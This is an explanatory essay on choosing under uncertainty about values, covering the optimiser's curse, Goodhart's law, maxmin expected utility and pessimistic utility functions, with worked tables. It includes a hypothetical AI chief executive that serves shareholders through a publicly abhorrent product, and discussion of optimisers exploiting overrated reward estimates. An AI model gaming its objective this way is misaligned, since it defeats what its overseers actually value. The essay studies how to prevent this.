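# Knightian uncertainty about values: worst-case rules over candidate utilities, and utility functions that turn pessimistic outside known territory

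## What is the problem, and what are the two answers?

A utility function assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for better situations. Economists use utility functions to describe people's preferences, and engineers use them to set a goal for a machine. Nobody has managed to write one that covers everything people care about, so anyone who wants to use one has to work from a utility estimate, which may be wrong. A person can stipulate the estimate, or a program can learn it from human judgements or behaviour. A common kind in machine learning is the reward model, a network that engineers train on people's preferences. They then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs.

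The evidence behind an estimate of value covers only some situations. People can judge only what they have met or can picture well enough to have a view on. Stuart Armstrong, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people want, calls these situations the human training distribution in *Beyond the human training distribution*. Known territory is the set of situations that the evidence about value bears on closely. For a learned function, this is its training distribution. Errors inside known territory tend to be small, and people are likely to notice them. Outside it, the function still assigns a number to every situation, but nothing about the number shows whether any evidence supports it.

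This does harm mainly when someone acts on the unsupported numbers. An optimiser searches widely and takes the option with the highest score, which tends to be one that the estimate overrates (the optimiser's curse). Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use the story of King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. The genie optimises the wish as given, although it specifies the king's preferences inaccurately. A king who had pictured touching only stones and furniture would not have noticed the error.

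There are two broad ways to guard against this. One is to keep many utility functions that fit the evidence and rely on the more pessimistic values they assign. The other is to use a single utility function whose values fall as situations get further from the evidence. Both respond to a kind of ignorance that economists described long before reward models existed.

### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits, and he thought confusion over the word "risk" had hidden the answer. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and called the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty". We face a risk when we know, from calculation or past records, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. Under uncertainty we don't know this, usually because the situation is too unlike any other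 for us to form such a group.

Knight sorted cases by how well one can classify them. The chance of a six on a fair die follows from general principles. The chance that a building burns down does not, but an insurer can count fires among roughly similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory weighs whatever he can measure and ends with an estimate. Knight thought it meaningless to speak of calculating the probability that this estimate is wrong, or of finding it by counting, since there are too few similar cases. He did not think the boundary between these cases was sharp, because nothing is absolutely unique, and with a loose enough standard of similarity one can always count how many factory extensions have succeeded. The boundary of known territory is also gradual, since a situation can closely or only slightly resemble the ones already judged.

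Knight wrote that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing a single isolated decision, who turns their opinion into odds and treats them like any other odds. His distinction does not include a rule of caution. But he did insist that a decision-maker exercises judgement twice, first in forming an estimate and then in judging how far to trust it, and that what the person does depends as much on the second judgement as on the first. A utility estimate that returns a single number omits the second judgement, and both remedies are attempts to restore it.

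Economists have argued since then over whether this kind of uncertainty exists. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it does. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024), he notes that John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in the same year as Knight, and lists artificial intelligence among the problems where the distinction may matter. He describes people who can name the bad outcomes of a course of action but know little or nothing about how likely each one is. He warns that eliminating the worst case, though tempting, can impose high costs or throw away large benefits.

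Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, is uncertainty for which a person has no probabilities she is prepared to rely on. People can nearly always name a probability when pressed, so what matters is how much they would stake on it. Defining the term this way settles part of the dispute.

### What will happen, and how good it would be

Both outcomes and values can be uncertain in this way. A surgeon may not know whether an operation will succeed. Even if the patient knew exactly how it would turn out, he might not know whether a longer life without speech would be worth having.

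Knight had a version of this separation. A producer must predict the quantity and quality of the goods he will make, and also the wants they are meant to satisfy. Consumers could in principle take on the second task by ordering ahead, but they seldom do, mainly, Knight said, because the consumer does not know "what he will want, and how much, and how badly". The producer still finds out eventually whether he predicted those wants correctly, because the goods either sell or don't. Uncertainty about value can remain after every such test, since we may know exactly what a plan would bring about, including what people would buy and say, and still be unsure whether it would be good.

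More recently, the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley has made the same division for machines. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, he argues that any system able to do science must know where its models stop working. Each scientific model has a region of validity, and he says a model of human values has one too. To predict whether people will be happy with an outcome, the system has to stay inside both regions, because it must predict both the outcome and how people will judge it. So a plan may involve only routine engineering and still lead to outcomes far outside the region where the system can predict what people will value.

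RogerDearnaley uses "Knightian" more loosely than Knight did. He contrasts it with stochastic uncertainty, meaning chance with a distribution one understands, and extends it to any case where one is unsure which model applies or what values its parameters take. His agent assigns weights to its hypotheses but treats those weights as unreliable, because they began as informed guesses and evidence has not yet corrected them. This looser sense suits the problem of learned values, since a learning system will usually have some weights but may not be able to rely on them.

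### A small example

Suppose an agent must choose between three plans. It knows exactly what each plan would bring about, but not how valuable the results would be. Three utility functions, u1, u2 and u3, fit all the evidence so far, so we call them candidate utilities. The agent gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last column shows the weighted average, and the distances from known territory are assumed values in arbitrary units.

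| Plan | Distance from known territory | u1 (0.5) | u2 (0.3) | u3 (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Variant | 1 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 12.4 |
| Novel | 10 | 60 | 30 | −50 | 29 |

Three functions can fit the same evidence and still differ by 110 points on one plan if the plan changes something that was constant in the evidence. For example, if every situation people have judged so far left their privacy intact, their judgements show nothing about how much privacy matters. A function that gives privacy almost no weight then fits the record as well as one that gives it a great deal. Familiar leaves privacy alone, so the three functions give it the same score. Variant reduces privacy a little in exchange for a modest gain in other goods. Novel abolishes privacy in exchange for a very large gain, which is excellent according to u1 and disastrous according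 to u3.

An agent that maximises the average picks Novel, whose score is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × (−50) = 29. Its comfortable lead depends on the weights. If the weight of u3 rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the other two shrink in proportion, to 0.375 and 0.225, Novel drops to 9.25, below Familiar at 10 and Variant at 11.55. If the 0.2 came from a long record of comparable cases, the choice would be a risk in Knight's sense, and the agent could defend the gamble by citing that record. The story about privacy has no such record. The weights are a hunch about which function is more natural, and a hunch can easily be off by a factor of two.

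### Two answers

The first answer leaves the candidates as they are and changes the rule for choosing. In RogerDearnaley's formulation, the agent should pessimise over the uncertainty in its hypotheses. It starts with a range of guessed weights instead of a single set, updates the whole range on the evidence, and then evaluates its plans as though the less favourable weights were right. Taken to the extreme, this becomes the worst-case rule, which ranks plans by their lowest expected utility over the candidates. The lowest scores in the table are 10, 9 and −50, so the rule picks Familiar. A milder version uses a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate's mean minus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation. RogerDearnaley has suggested a multiple of five as a rule of thumb. The plans' standard deviations are 0, about 1.9 and about 41.6, which gives bounds of 10, 2.9 and −179, so this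 version also picks Familiar. Stating a standard deviation already requires probabilities of a kind, so this usage has moved far from Knight's. *Learning to be Cautious* describes a similar system, in which the agent represents its uncertainty about the reward function with an ensemble of neural networks and computes a policy that is robust across them.

The second answer keeps the decision rule and changes the utility function. RogerDearnaley proposes a low prior, under which the agent should presume, before it has any evidence, that a state far from those it has observed has low utility. He argues that people have spent a long time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large or random change is far more likely to make things worse than better, and at worst could end the human race. If a distant state were plainly good and within reach, people would probably have brought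 it about already. The agent can still maximise a single function, because the pessimism is built into it. For example, if that function is the average in the table minus 2 points for each unit of distance, the scores become 10, 10.4 and 9, and the agent picks Variant. At 3 points per unit, they become 10, 9.4 and −1, and it picks Familiar.

RogerDearnaley sometimes sets the pessimistic value at roughly what random action would produce, rather than at the lowest conceivable value. He argues that mistakes drag a well-ordered situation towards that poor state, and that only an opponent with contrary aims is likely to push it lower. Similarly, a student who guesses every question on a test with five options each will score about 20 per cent; to score zero, the student would have to know the answers and avoid them. This gives a general floor for pessimism, but finding the corresponding number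 for a given utility function is a separate problem.

He originally recommended the two answers together. The low prior keeps the agent near known territory, and the pessimistic rule is still needed there because even a search among well-understood options turns up overrated ones. In a later comment he ranked the pessimistic rule first. He claimed that pessimism over hypotheses has "the correct functional form" and that a hand-set penalty for unfamiliar situations does not. He added that this pessimism can recede as the agent learns. If people looked into the trade that Novel offers and ruled out u3, Novel's lowest remaining score would be 30 and the worst-case rule would choose it, whereas a hand-set penalty would keep blocking new ideas, including good ones.

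The claim is plausible for a crude penalty but less clearly true for a careful one. A designer might make the penalty grow only where the candidate utilities would have diverged, and update the boundary of known territory whenever new judgements arrive. The comparison then depends on what a single function can reproduce and how much work it takes to build.

### When there may be no fact to find

The example has so far treated the value of Novel as definite but unknown to the agent. Armstrong doubts that strange situations always have a definite value, and *Beyond the human training distribution* illustrates his doubt with an AI chief executive. Its owners have trained it, on examples of good and bad business decisions, to maximise the price of a company's stock. Rather than hack the stock ticker, it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue,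 as assistants and companions, and it hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public recoils, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. As the AI planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which bring them prestige, listen well and skilfully manage their social media accounts.

Armstrong separates two surprises in the story. The first is that the AI has stopped raising the share price and found another way to benefit shareholders. One can assess this by estimating what the bears are worth to their owners and comparing that with the value of the lost stock. The second, the morality of making the bears, is harder to assess. People might compare the bears to pets, to servants or to human tissue used in medicine, and these analogies lead to different conclusions. Armstrong says he could judge it either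 way, depending on the circumstances, and would want to know more about the bears' capacity to suffer. Some of this uncertainty comes from missing information, but he also thinks the verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first, or on how a person happens to hear of the case. He calls human values in such places "under- (but not un-)defined". People can extend their values to these cases without absurdity, but their earlier values do not fully determine how.

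Armstrong thinks a very capable agent could not avoid such cases, however cautious it was, because even a mostly good policy has odd side effects, and the agent must decide which to allow and which to spend resources preventing. The stakes can also be far higher than a few toys. Imperfect computer copies of human minds might end death but alter the personalities of those they preserve, and people have no settled view of how much alteration would be acceptable.

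The columns of the table can therefore be read in two ways. If the value of Novel is a fact, u1, u2 and u3 are rival hypotheses about it, at most one is correct, and the weight of 0.2 on u3 is a guess at how likely u3 is to be correct. If there is no such fact yet, the three are different ways people could extend their values, and the weight can at most mean how likely people are to settle on u3, assuming undefined values can be learned at all. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but the worst-case rule serves a different purpose in each. On the first reading, it protects the agent against being wrong about value. On the second, it requires a plan that people could accept however they extend their values, and Novel fails because one possible extension gives it a value of −50.

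## Why not maximise the average of the candidate utilities?

The standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to weight each possibility by its probability and take the option with the highest average. An agent that follows this advice in the small example picks Novel. The average takes account of all three candidate utilities, but the agent still needs more caution because searching for the highest average favours options whose averages are too high.

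### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a person choosing among n options. Each option x has a true value μ(x), which she could find with unlimited time and money, but she has only an estimate V(x) from a limited study. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, so that the error averages zero for any option she fixes in advance. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, she should still expect its true value to be lower than that estimate.

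To prove this, let a be the option with the highest true value and b the option with the highest estimate. Her disappointment is V(b) − μ(b). This is at least V(b) − μ(a), because no option has a higher true value than a, and that is at least V(a) − μ(a), because no option has a higher estimate than b. Since a does not depend on the estimates, the error in its estimate, V(a) − μ(a), averages zero. The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive unless a always has the highest estimate.

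Suppose all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(v) is the chance that one error falls below v, the chance that all n do is Φ(v) to the power n. Under this distribution, the highest error averages 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It grows because the person is looking at more estimates, though each is as accurate as before. A powerful optimiser searches more options than a weak one, so it suffers more from the same errors.

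The expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. If the true values of three options are −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54, and the person picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. The article originally gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported as the options' true values move apart. Errors that all the options share also cause less disappointment, because they raise or lower every estimate together. The weights in the small example are a shared source of error, but changing them affects Novel's estimate far more than Variant's.

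An inflated estimate need not lead to a bad choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the options look alike beforehand and all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the person should expect it to be worse than its estimate. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so a person who takes the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than she would have from the first.

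### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, meaning a distribution for the true value that the person held before the study. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error is normal with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule then gives a revised estimate of

m + k(V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

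An exact estimate has k = 1 and doesn't change. A very noisy one has k close to 0 and moves nearly all the way to the prior mean. The person then picks the option with the highest revised estimate.

Revising the estimates in this way removes the expected disappointment completely if the prior is right. The original estimates are correct on average given the true values, but the person knows the estimates, not the true values. The revised figures are correct on average given those estimates. The estimates also determine which option has the highest revised figure, so picking that option introduces no new bias.

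In the small example, suppose the agent has a prior mean of 10 for every plan's value and treats the plan's average as a measurement of that value, with the standard deviation across the candidates as the measurement error. The revised scores then depend on how widely the agent thinks plans' values vary.

| Plan | Average | Standard deviation of error | Revised, prior spread 10 | Revised, prior spread 30 |
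|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Variant | 12.4 | 1.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Novel | 29 | 41.6 | 11.0 | 16.5 |

The agent now chooses Variant with a prior spread of 10 and goes back to Novel with a spread of 30, switching at about 15.7. Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, sets out the Bayesian remedy in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) and then asks, "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions it requires. Gelman's answer for ordinary statistical problems is a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the whole group of options under study. That works for a hundred similar medical treatments, but it's much less help with Novel, which has no group of similar plans. Knight called this situation uncertainty.

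Much of the curse can remain if the prior is wrong. In the earlier example of a hundred equally good options, with errors of standard deviation 1, the person might wrongly believe that the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1. She would then shrink every estimate by half and still overrate the winner by about 1.25.

Shrinking the averages makes sense only if the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are themselves rough guesses. If the weights already express everything the agent knows, the average of 29 is its best estimate of Novel's value, and shrinking it would count the same uncertainty twice.

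### One large overestimate is enough

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) studies programs that have to learn how to act from a fixed set of data, without trying anything out. Its first theorem applies more generally, to any choice made by maximising a stand-in for the real objective, and requires no probabilities.

Let f(x) be the true value of option x and g(x) the stand-in's score for it. Let a be the option with the highest true value and b the option with the highest score. Then the loss from choosing b satisfies

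f(a) − f(b) ≤ min over x of { [f(a) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] } + max over x of { g(x) − f(x) }.

(With infinitely many options, the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum.) The first bracket is how much worse x is than the best option, and the second is how far g underrates x. The theorem takes the minimum over all options, so this part is small as long as at least one good option gets a fair score. The last part is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if g overrates no option by much.

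To prove it, take any option x and write the loss as

[f(a) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(b)] + [g(b) − f(b)].

The third bracket cannot be positive, because b has the highest score. The fourth is the overestimate of b, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate.

If u3 is the true utility function in the small example, the best plan is Familiar, with a value of 10, but an agent maximising the average picks Novel, whose value is −50, and so loses 60 points. The average scores Familiar correctly and overrates Variant by only 3.4, but it overrates Novel by 79, which is why the agent chooses wrongly. A different stand-in for the true utility function, scoring Familiar at 10, Variant at −100 and Novel at −1,000, would have much larger errors, yet an agent maximising it would choose Familiar and lose nothing. Underestimates do little harm only when some good plan is not underrated. If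 u1 were true, the same stand-in would lose the agent 50 points, because it underrates the best plan and no other plan is close to it in value.

Buckman and colleagues show that the loss reaches the bound in some cases. They argue that a real agent would often come near it, because most tasks allow an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones, while the data cover a small fraction of either. Some of the badly covered policies will get scores that are much too high, and most of those will be bad. Buckman and colleagues therefore recommend accepting more underestimation in return for less overestimation, and derive two families of algorithms that do so.

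### Goodhart's law

These results give precise versions of Goodhart's law, the older observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes several ways this happens, two of which matter here.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. An option with a very high measure probably has both a high value and some positive noise, so its true value tends to be lower than its measure. This is the optimiser's curse, and someone who knows how large the noise is can correct for it with shrinkage.

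In extremal Goodhart, the relation between measure and goal breaks down in extreme situations. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* describes how scores become less and less correlated with true value as an agent searches for policies with ever higher expected scores. This can happen even if the agent averages over a distribution of utility functions. The privacy story is an example, and an error rate measured on familiar plans would be far too low for Novel.

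How much an optimiser loses also depends on how common extreme errors are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that a normally distributed quantity at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1 per cent chance of being at least 5 above it. Because each further step is so improbable, a very high score most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error, so selecting for high scores still brings some real value. If enormous errors are much more common than enormous values, the highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and further search adds little or no real value.

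### Armstrong's case for the average

Armstrong thinks people blame expected utility for mistakes they made in writing down the utility function. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, he imagines a robot that earns a point for each turn it spends in the correct one of two squares. It puts a probability of 50.1 per cent on the left square and 49.9 per cent on the right. To maximise its expected reward, it goes left and stays there, giving the other possibility no weight in practice. Although this looks like a Goodhart failure, no other policy has a higher expected reward if the rewards really are as stated. Armstrong argues that such behaviour alarms us because we know something about our values that the reward functions leave out. For instance, if the reward grew with the square root of the time spent in the correct square, the robot would do best to divide its time almost equally.

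He works out a larger case in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. An agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables, and the value of a variable is roughly the square root of what the agent puts into it. People care about 105 of the variables. The agent knows 5 of these, but doesn't know which of the remaining 1,000 variables are the other 100. If its utility function covers only the 5 known variables, it puts 200 units into each, raising each to about 14, and leaves the rest at zero.

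Suppose instead that the agent maximises the expected average of all 105 variables that people care about. Each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so the agent puts some resources into each. A short calculation puts each known variable at about 8.2 and each unknown one at about 0.8. Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", so that raising them takes 40 times as many resources. The agent barely raises these, although people very likely care about some of them.

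His last version changes the utility function to the lowest value among the 105 variables, to reflect the idea that human value is fragile and losing one important thing can spoil the rest. With few stiff variables, the agent gambles that none of them matters. With 40, the chance that at least one matters is about 99 per cent, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables together. The agent behaves very cautiously because each candidate utility takes a minimum, but it still averages over the candidates and maximises expected utility in the usual way.

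The example depends on information the agent may not have. Armstrong admits that in practice nobody would give the agent a list of the 1,000 variables, and that the agent might not know whether people want a given variable to be high or low.

### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), which disputes Armstrong's view. Demski starts from the intuition that if a roughly correct utility function becomes dangerous under strong optimisation, a weighted mixture of such functions should too, since the mixture is also only roughly correct. The mixture may be closer to the truth and so withstand somewhat more optimisation before it breaks down.

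He then examines the Bayesian proof that shrinkage removes disappointment, which assumes that the prior is correct. A weaker and more common assumption is realisability, which means that the true utility function is among the candidates. Without realisability, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it collects. Suppose Novel would also end close friendship, which no situation so far has threatened and which has no effect on u1, u2 or u3. Then no weighting of the three would give Novel the right score. A worst-case rule over the three would also miss this loss, although here it rejects Novel anyway because of u3.

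Demski would rather require calibration. If options that an agent scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers such scores. Bayesian learning does not guarantee this correction when realisability fails. But calibration relies on a record of past mistakes, and there is no such record for extreme situations that the agent has rarely or never met.

Even if the true utility function is among the candidates, maximising the average can leave it at its minimum. The function's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the resources. Suppose every candidate runs from 0 to 1, and the agent has two options. The first gives the true function 0 and all the others 1, and the second does the reverse. If the true function has weight w, the first option averages 1 − w and the second averages w, so the agent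 chooses the first whenever w is below one half. Demski points out that the candidates will usually overlap, since they fit the same evidence, and that this makes the worst case less likely. But they overlap most in known territory, and an optimiser has reason to search outside it, where there are far more options and the average can go higher.

Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources, and that maximising the average will protect a key variable if the true utility falls steeply when that variable is lost. The small example supports this. With a weight of 0.2 and a score of −50 for Novel, u3 does not stop the agent from choosing Novel. If that score were −150, Novel's average would drop from 29 to 9 and the agent would choose Variant, as it would for any score below −133. If the score stayed at −50, u3 would need a weight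 of about 0.38 to change the choice, which is still less than half.

This reply defends averaging only when someone has already written the steep loss into the utility function. It also raises the question of what the numbers mean. If u3 only describes what people prefer, their choices may not determine whether its worst score should be −50 or −150 on u1's scale.

Armstrong agreed with Demski that realisability is necessary. He proposed defining the correct utility as the result of a specified process for constructing it from human preferences, and making the set of candidates so large that it surely contains that result. Demski was not convinced that this is the safer course, partly because he doubts that people have an exact utility function for the process to find. Armstrong thought they agreed that extra information of this kind lessens the problem, but said it was unclear whether such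 information could remove the problem completely.

One commenter proposed a weaker condition than realisability. The true utility function need not be among the candidates if every plan it would rule out is also ruled out by at least one candidate. This helps only if the decision rule lets a single candidate block a plan. Maximising the average doesn't, because high scores from the other candidates can outweigh one candidate's low score.

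### A gamble that depends on one part in a billion

RogerDearnaley uses an example with two actions to show how much can depend on a guessed weight. Action A is familiar and almost certainly has a utility of 1. Action B has a utility of −1,000,000,000 under a hypothesis with a 1 per cent probability, and 10,000,002 under one with a 99 per cent probability. He gives B's average as about 1.98, which would make B look better than A.

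The arithmetic is wrong. One per cent of the loss is −10,000,000, but 99 per cent of the gain is only 9,900,001.98, so B's average is about −99,998. An agent maximising the average would choose A, so the example as given is no argument against averaging. Raising the gain to about 10,101,012.1 fixes the example, because B's average is then 1.98 and the agent chooses B.

Now suppose the probability of disaster rises from 0.01 to 0.010000001. The two outcomes are about 1.01 billion points apart, so moving one billionth of probability from the good outcome to the bad one lowers B's average by about 1.01. That average is now 0.97, just below A's, so the rule chooses A instead. A second increase of the same size makes B's average negative. The average therefore favours B only because of the ninth decimal place of the probability, and no one could estimate the probability of a hypothesis about human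 values that precisely.

RogerDearnaley would take A and look for a safe way to learn more about B. An agent maximising the average would also investigate if it could, since learning which hypothesis is true before choosing would raise its expected score from about 2 to about 10 million. RogerDearnaley also argued to Demski that an uncertain agent has every reason to ask people before it acts. Demski replied that further questions eventually stop being worth asking, and that the agent will then optimise hard over whatever uncertainty is left.

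The average does not depend on where the 1 per cent came from. RogerDearnaley accepts that if the chance were known exactly, there would be nothing more to find out and the agent could only take the gamble or leave it. If the 1 per cent is a guess that might as easily be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, the expected utility of B is still 1.98, because it depends only on the mean of the possible probabilities.

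## How does a worst-case rule over utility functions work?

Many people treat a guessed probability differently from a known one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown proportion. A person chooses an urn, names a colour, and wins 100 dollars if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing red from urn B fits these choices. If red and black are equally attractive in urn B, each must have a probability of one half, and then urn B should be as good as urn A.

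In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the person knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so she considers a set of them and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose her set contains every chance of red from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility equals dollars. A bet on red from urn B is worth 30, because the lowest chance of red is 0.3. A bet on black is also worth 30, because the chance of black falls to 0.3 when the chance of red is 0.7. Either bet on urn A is worth 50.

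In general, an act f assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and its value is

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of probability distributions, u is the person's utility function and E_P is the expected value under P. This is maxmin expected utility, since the person picks the act whose minimum is highest.

### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person ranks acts in this way if and only if her preferences satisfy certain conditions. They allow an outcome to be a lottery with known odds, so that acts can be mixed. The mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives f's result with probability α and h's with probability 1 − α, in every state. A constant act gives the same result in every state. The conditions are:

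- Weak order: she can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: she prefers f to g exactly when she prefers αf + (1 − α)h to αg + (1 − α)h, for any constant act h and any α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers some mixture of f and h to g, and prefers g to some other mixture of them.
- Monotonicity: if f's result is at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
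- Uncertainty aversion: if she is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as f.

Her preferences satisfy these five conditions exactly when some utility function u and some closed, convex set C represent them through J. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary. A sixth condition, that she strictly prefers some act to another, makes C unique.

Certainty-independence is the unusual condition. Standard expected utility theory requires it to hold for every act h, not only constant ones, which rules out a preference for hedging. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B. She now wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 50, though each bet alone is worth 30. The standard condition would require her to be indifferent between the coin toss and a bet on black. Certainty-independence lets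 her prefer the coin toss, because it covers only mixtures with constant acts, which cannot hedge anything.

The proof turns each act into a list of utilities, one per state. Certainty-independence implies that adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the list's value, and that multiplying every entry by a positive number multiplies the value by that number. Together with uncertainty aversion, this implies that the value of the sum of two lists is at least the sum of their values. For each list with a positive value, a separation theorem then gives a probability distribution under which that list's expectation equals its value and every other list's expectation is at least its own value. The proof builds the set C from these distributions, and each list's value is its minimum expectation over C. The version Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has the same axioms and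 theorem.

### From probabilities to utility functions

To apply this to the small example, we can treat the question of which candidate utility is correct as the unknown state of the world. C then becomes a set of weightings of the three candidates, and a plan x is worth

min over w in C of w1·u1(x) + w2·u2(x) + w3·u3(x).

If C contains only the weighting 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is the ordinary weighted average of the three scores. If C contains every possible weighting, the result is the lowest score, because a weighted average can't fall below its lowest entry and equals it when that entry has all the weight. The worst-case rule is therefore maxmin expected utility for an agent that trusts no weighting more than any other.

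Gilboa and Schmeidler use the same utility function in every state, so this translation works only if a point of utility means the same under every candidate. We assume that for now. Economists have also applied the worst-case rule directly to a set of utility functions. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, considers a person who knows the odds of every outcome but has no clear evaluation of the outcomes. He gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a person to rank lotteries by their lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, studies a broader family of preferences and links them to pessimism and a lack of confidence about how to evaluate consequences, or about one's future tastes. The interpretation based on future tastes suits cases where people have not yet settled what they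 value.

When outcomes are also uncertain, it matters whether the agent averages over outcomes before or after taking the worst case. Suppose a plan leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One candidate utility function assigns 10 to A and 0 to B, and another assigns 0 to A and 10 to B. The plan has an expected utility of 5 under both, so its value under Maccheroni's rule is 5. If the agent instead took the lowest score for each outcome and then averaged, the plan would be worth 0. This second method is always at least as pessimistic as the first, and it gives no credit for hedging between candidates. The two methods agree in the earlier example because the agent knows what each plan would bring about.

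### Rules that use the weights

The full worst-case rule gives a candidate utility function with a weight of one in a million as much influence as one with a weight of one half. Several milder rules take account of the weights, and even modest changes to them lead to different choices.

| Rule | Familiar | Variant | Novel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all candidates | 10 | 9 | −50 | Familiar |
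| Worst case over the likeliest, covering more than 75% | 10 | 12 | 30 | Novel |
| Worst case over the likeliest, covering more than 85% | 10 | 9 | −50 | Familiar |
| Weight of u3 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 | 10 | 11.6 | 9.3 | Variant |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 10 | 10.5 | −12.6 | Variant |

The second and third rows use a confidence set. The agent adds candidates to the set in order of weight, starting with the highest, until their total weight passes a threshold. It then takes the worst case over the set. With a 75 per cent threshold, the set contains only u1 and u2, whose weights total 0.8, so the agent ignores u3 and picks Novel. With an 85 per cent threshold, the set contains all three candidates and the agent picks Familiar. No threshold makes it pick Variant. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have designed an agent that chooses its models of the world in a similar way.

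The result also depends on how finely someone divides the candidates. Suppose u1 is really five almost identical functions with a weight of 0.1 each. The most likely candidates are now u2 at 0.3 and u3 at 0.2, so u3 enters the set before any version of u1, and the agent picks Familiar even at 75 per cent. Splitting a candidate into copies changes neither the average nor the full worst case.

The fourth row uses a range of guessed weights, as RogerDearnaley suggested. The weight on u3 can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, and u1 and u2 share the rest in their original proportions. Familiar's average is constant, while every other plan's average is lowest when u3's weight is 0.4, and the agent picks Variant. It would pick Novel if the upper limit were below about 0.38, and Familiar if it were above about 0.76. The agent's choice changes more gradually under this rule than with a confidence set,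 but the designer still has to choose the range's width.

The last row is a lower confidence bound. If the agent subtracts less than about 0.42 standard deviations, it picks Novel, and if it subtracts more than about 1.26, it picks Familiar. The bound is easy to compute, but it penalises unusually high scores as well as low ones. A fourth plan that scores 10 under u1 and u3 and 60 under u2 would be at least as good as Familiar under every candidate and 50 points better under u2. Its mean is 25 and its standard deviation is about 22.9, so subtracting one standard deviation gives a bound of 2.1, and the agent prefers Familiar. This breaks Gilboa and Schmeidler's monotonicity condition, which the worst-case rule always satisfies.

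### The soft minimum

A soft minimum moves smoothly between the average and the worst case. For a plan x it is

S_t(x) = −t log E[exp(−u(x)/t)],

where the expectation uses the agent's weights for the candidates and t is a positive number in the same units as utility. The exponential magnifies low scores, and it does so more strongly when t is small. As t grows, S_t approaches the average. As t falls towards zero, the lowest score dominates the expectation and S_t approaches the worst case.

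| t | Familiar | Variant | Novel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 12.4 | 19.1 | Novel |
| 10 | 10 | 12.2 | −33.9 | Variant |
| 1 | 10 | 10.5 | −48.4 | Variant |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.8 | −49.2 | Familiar |

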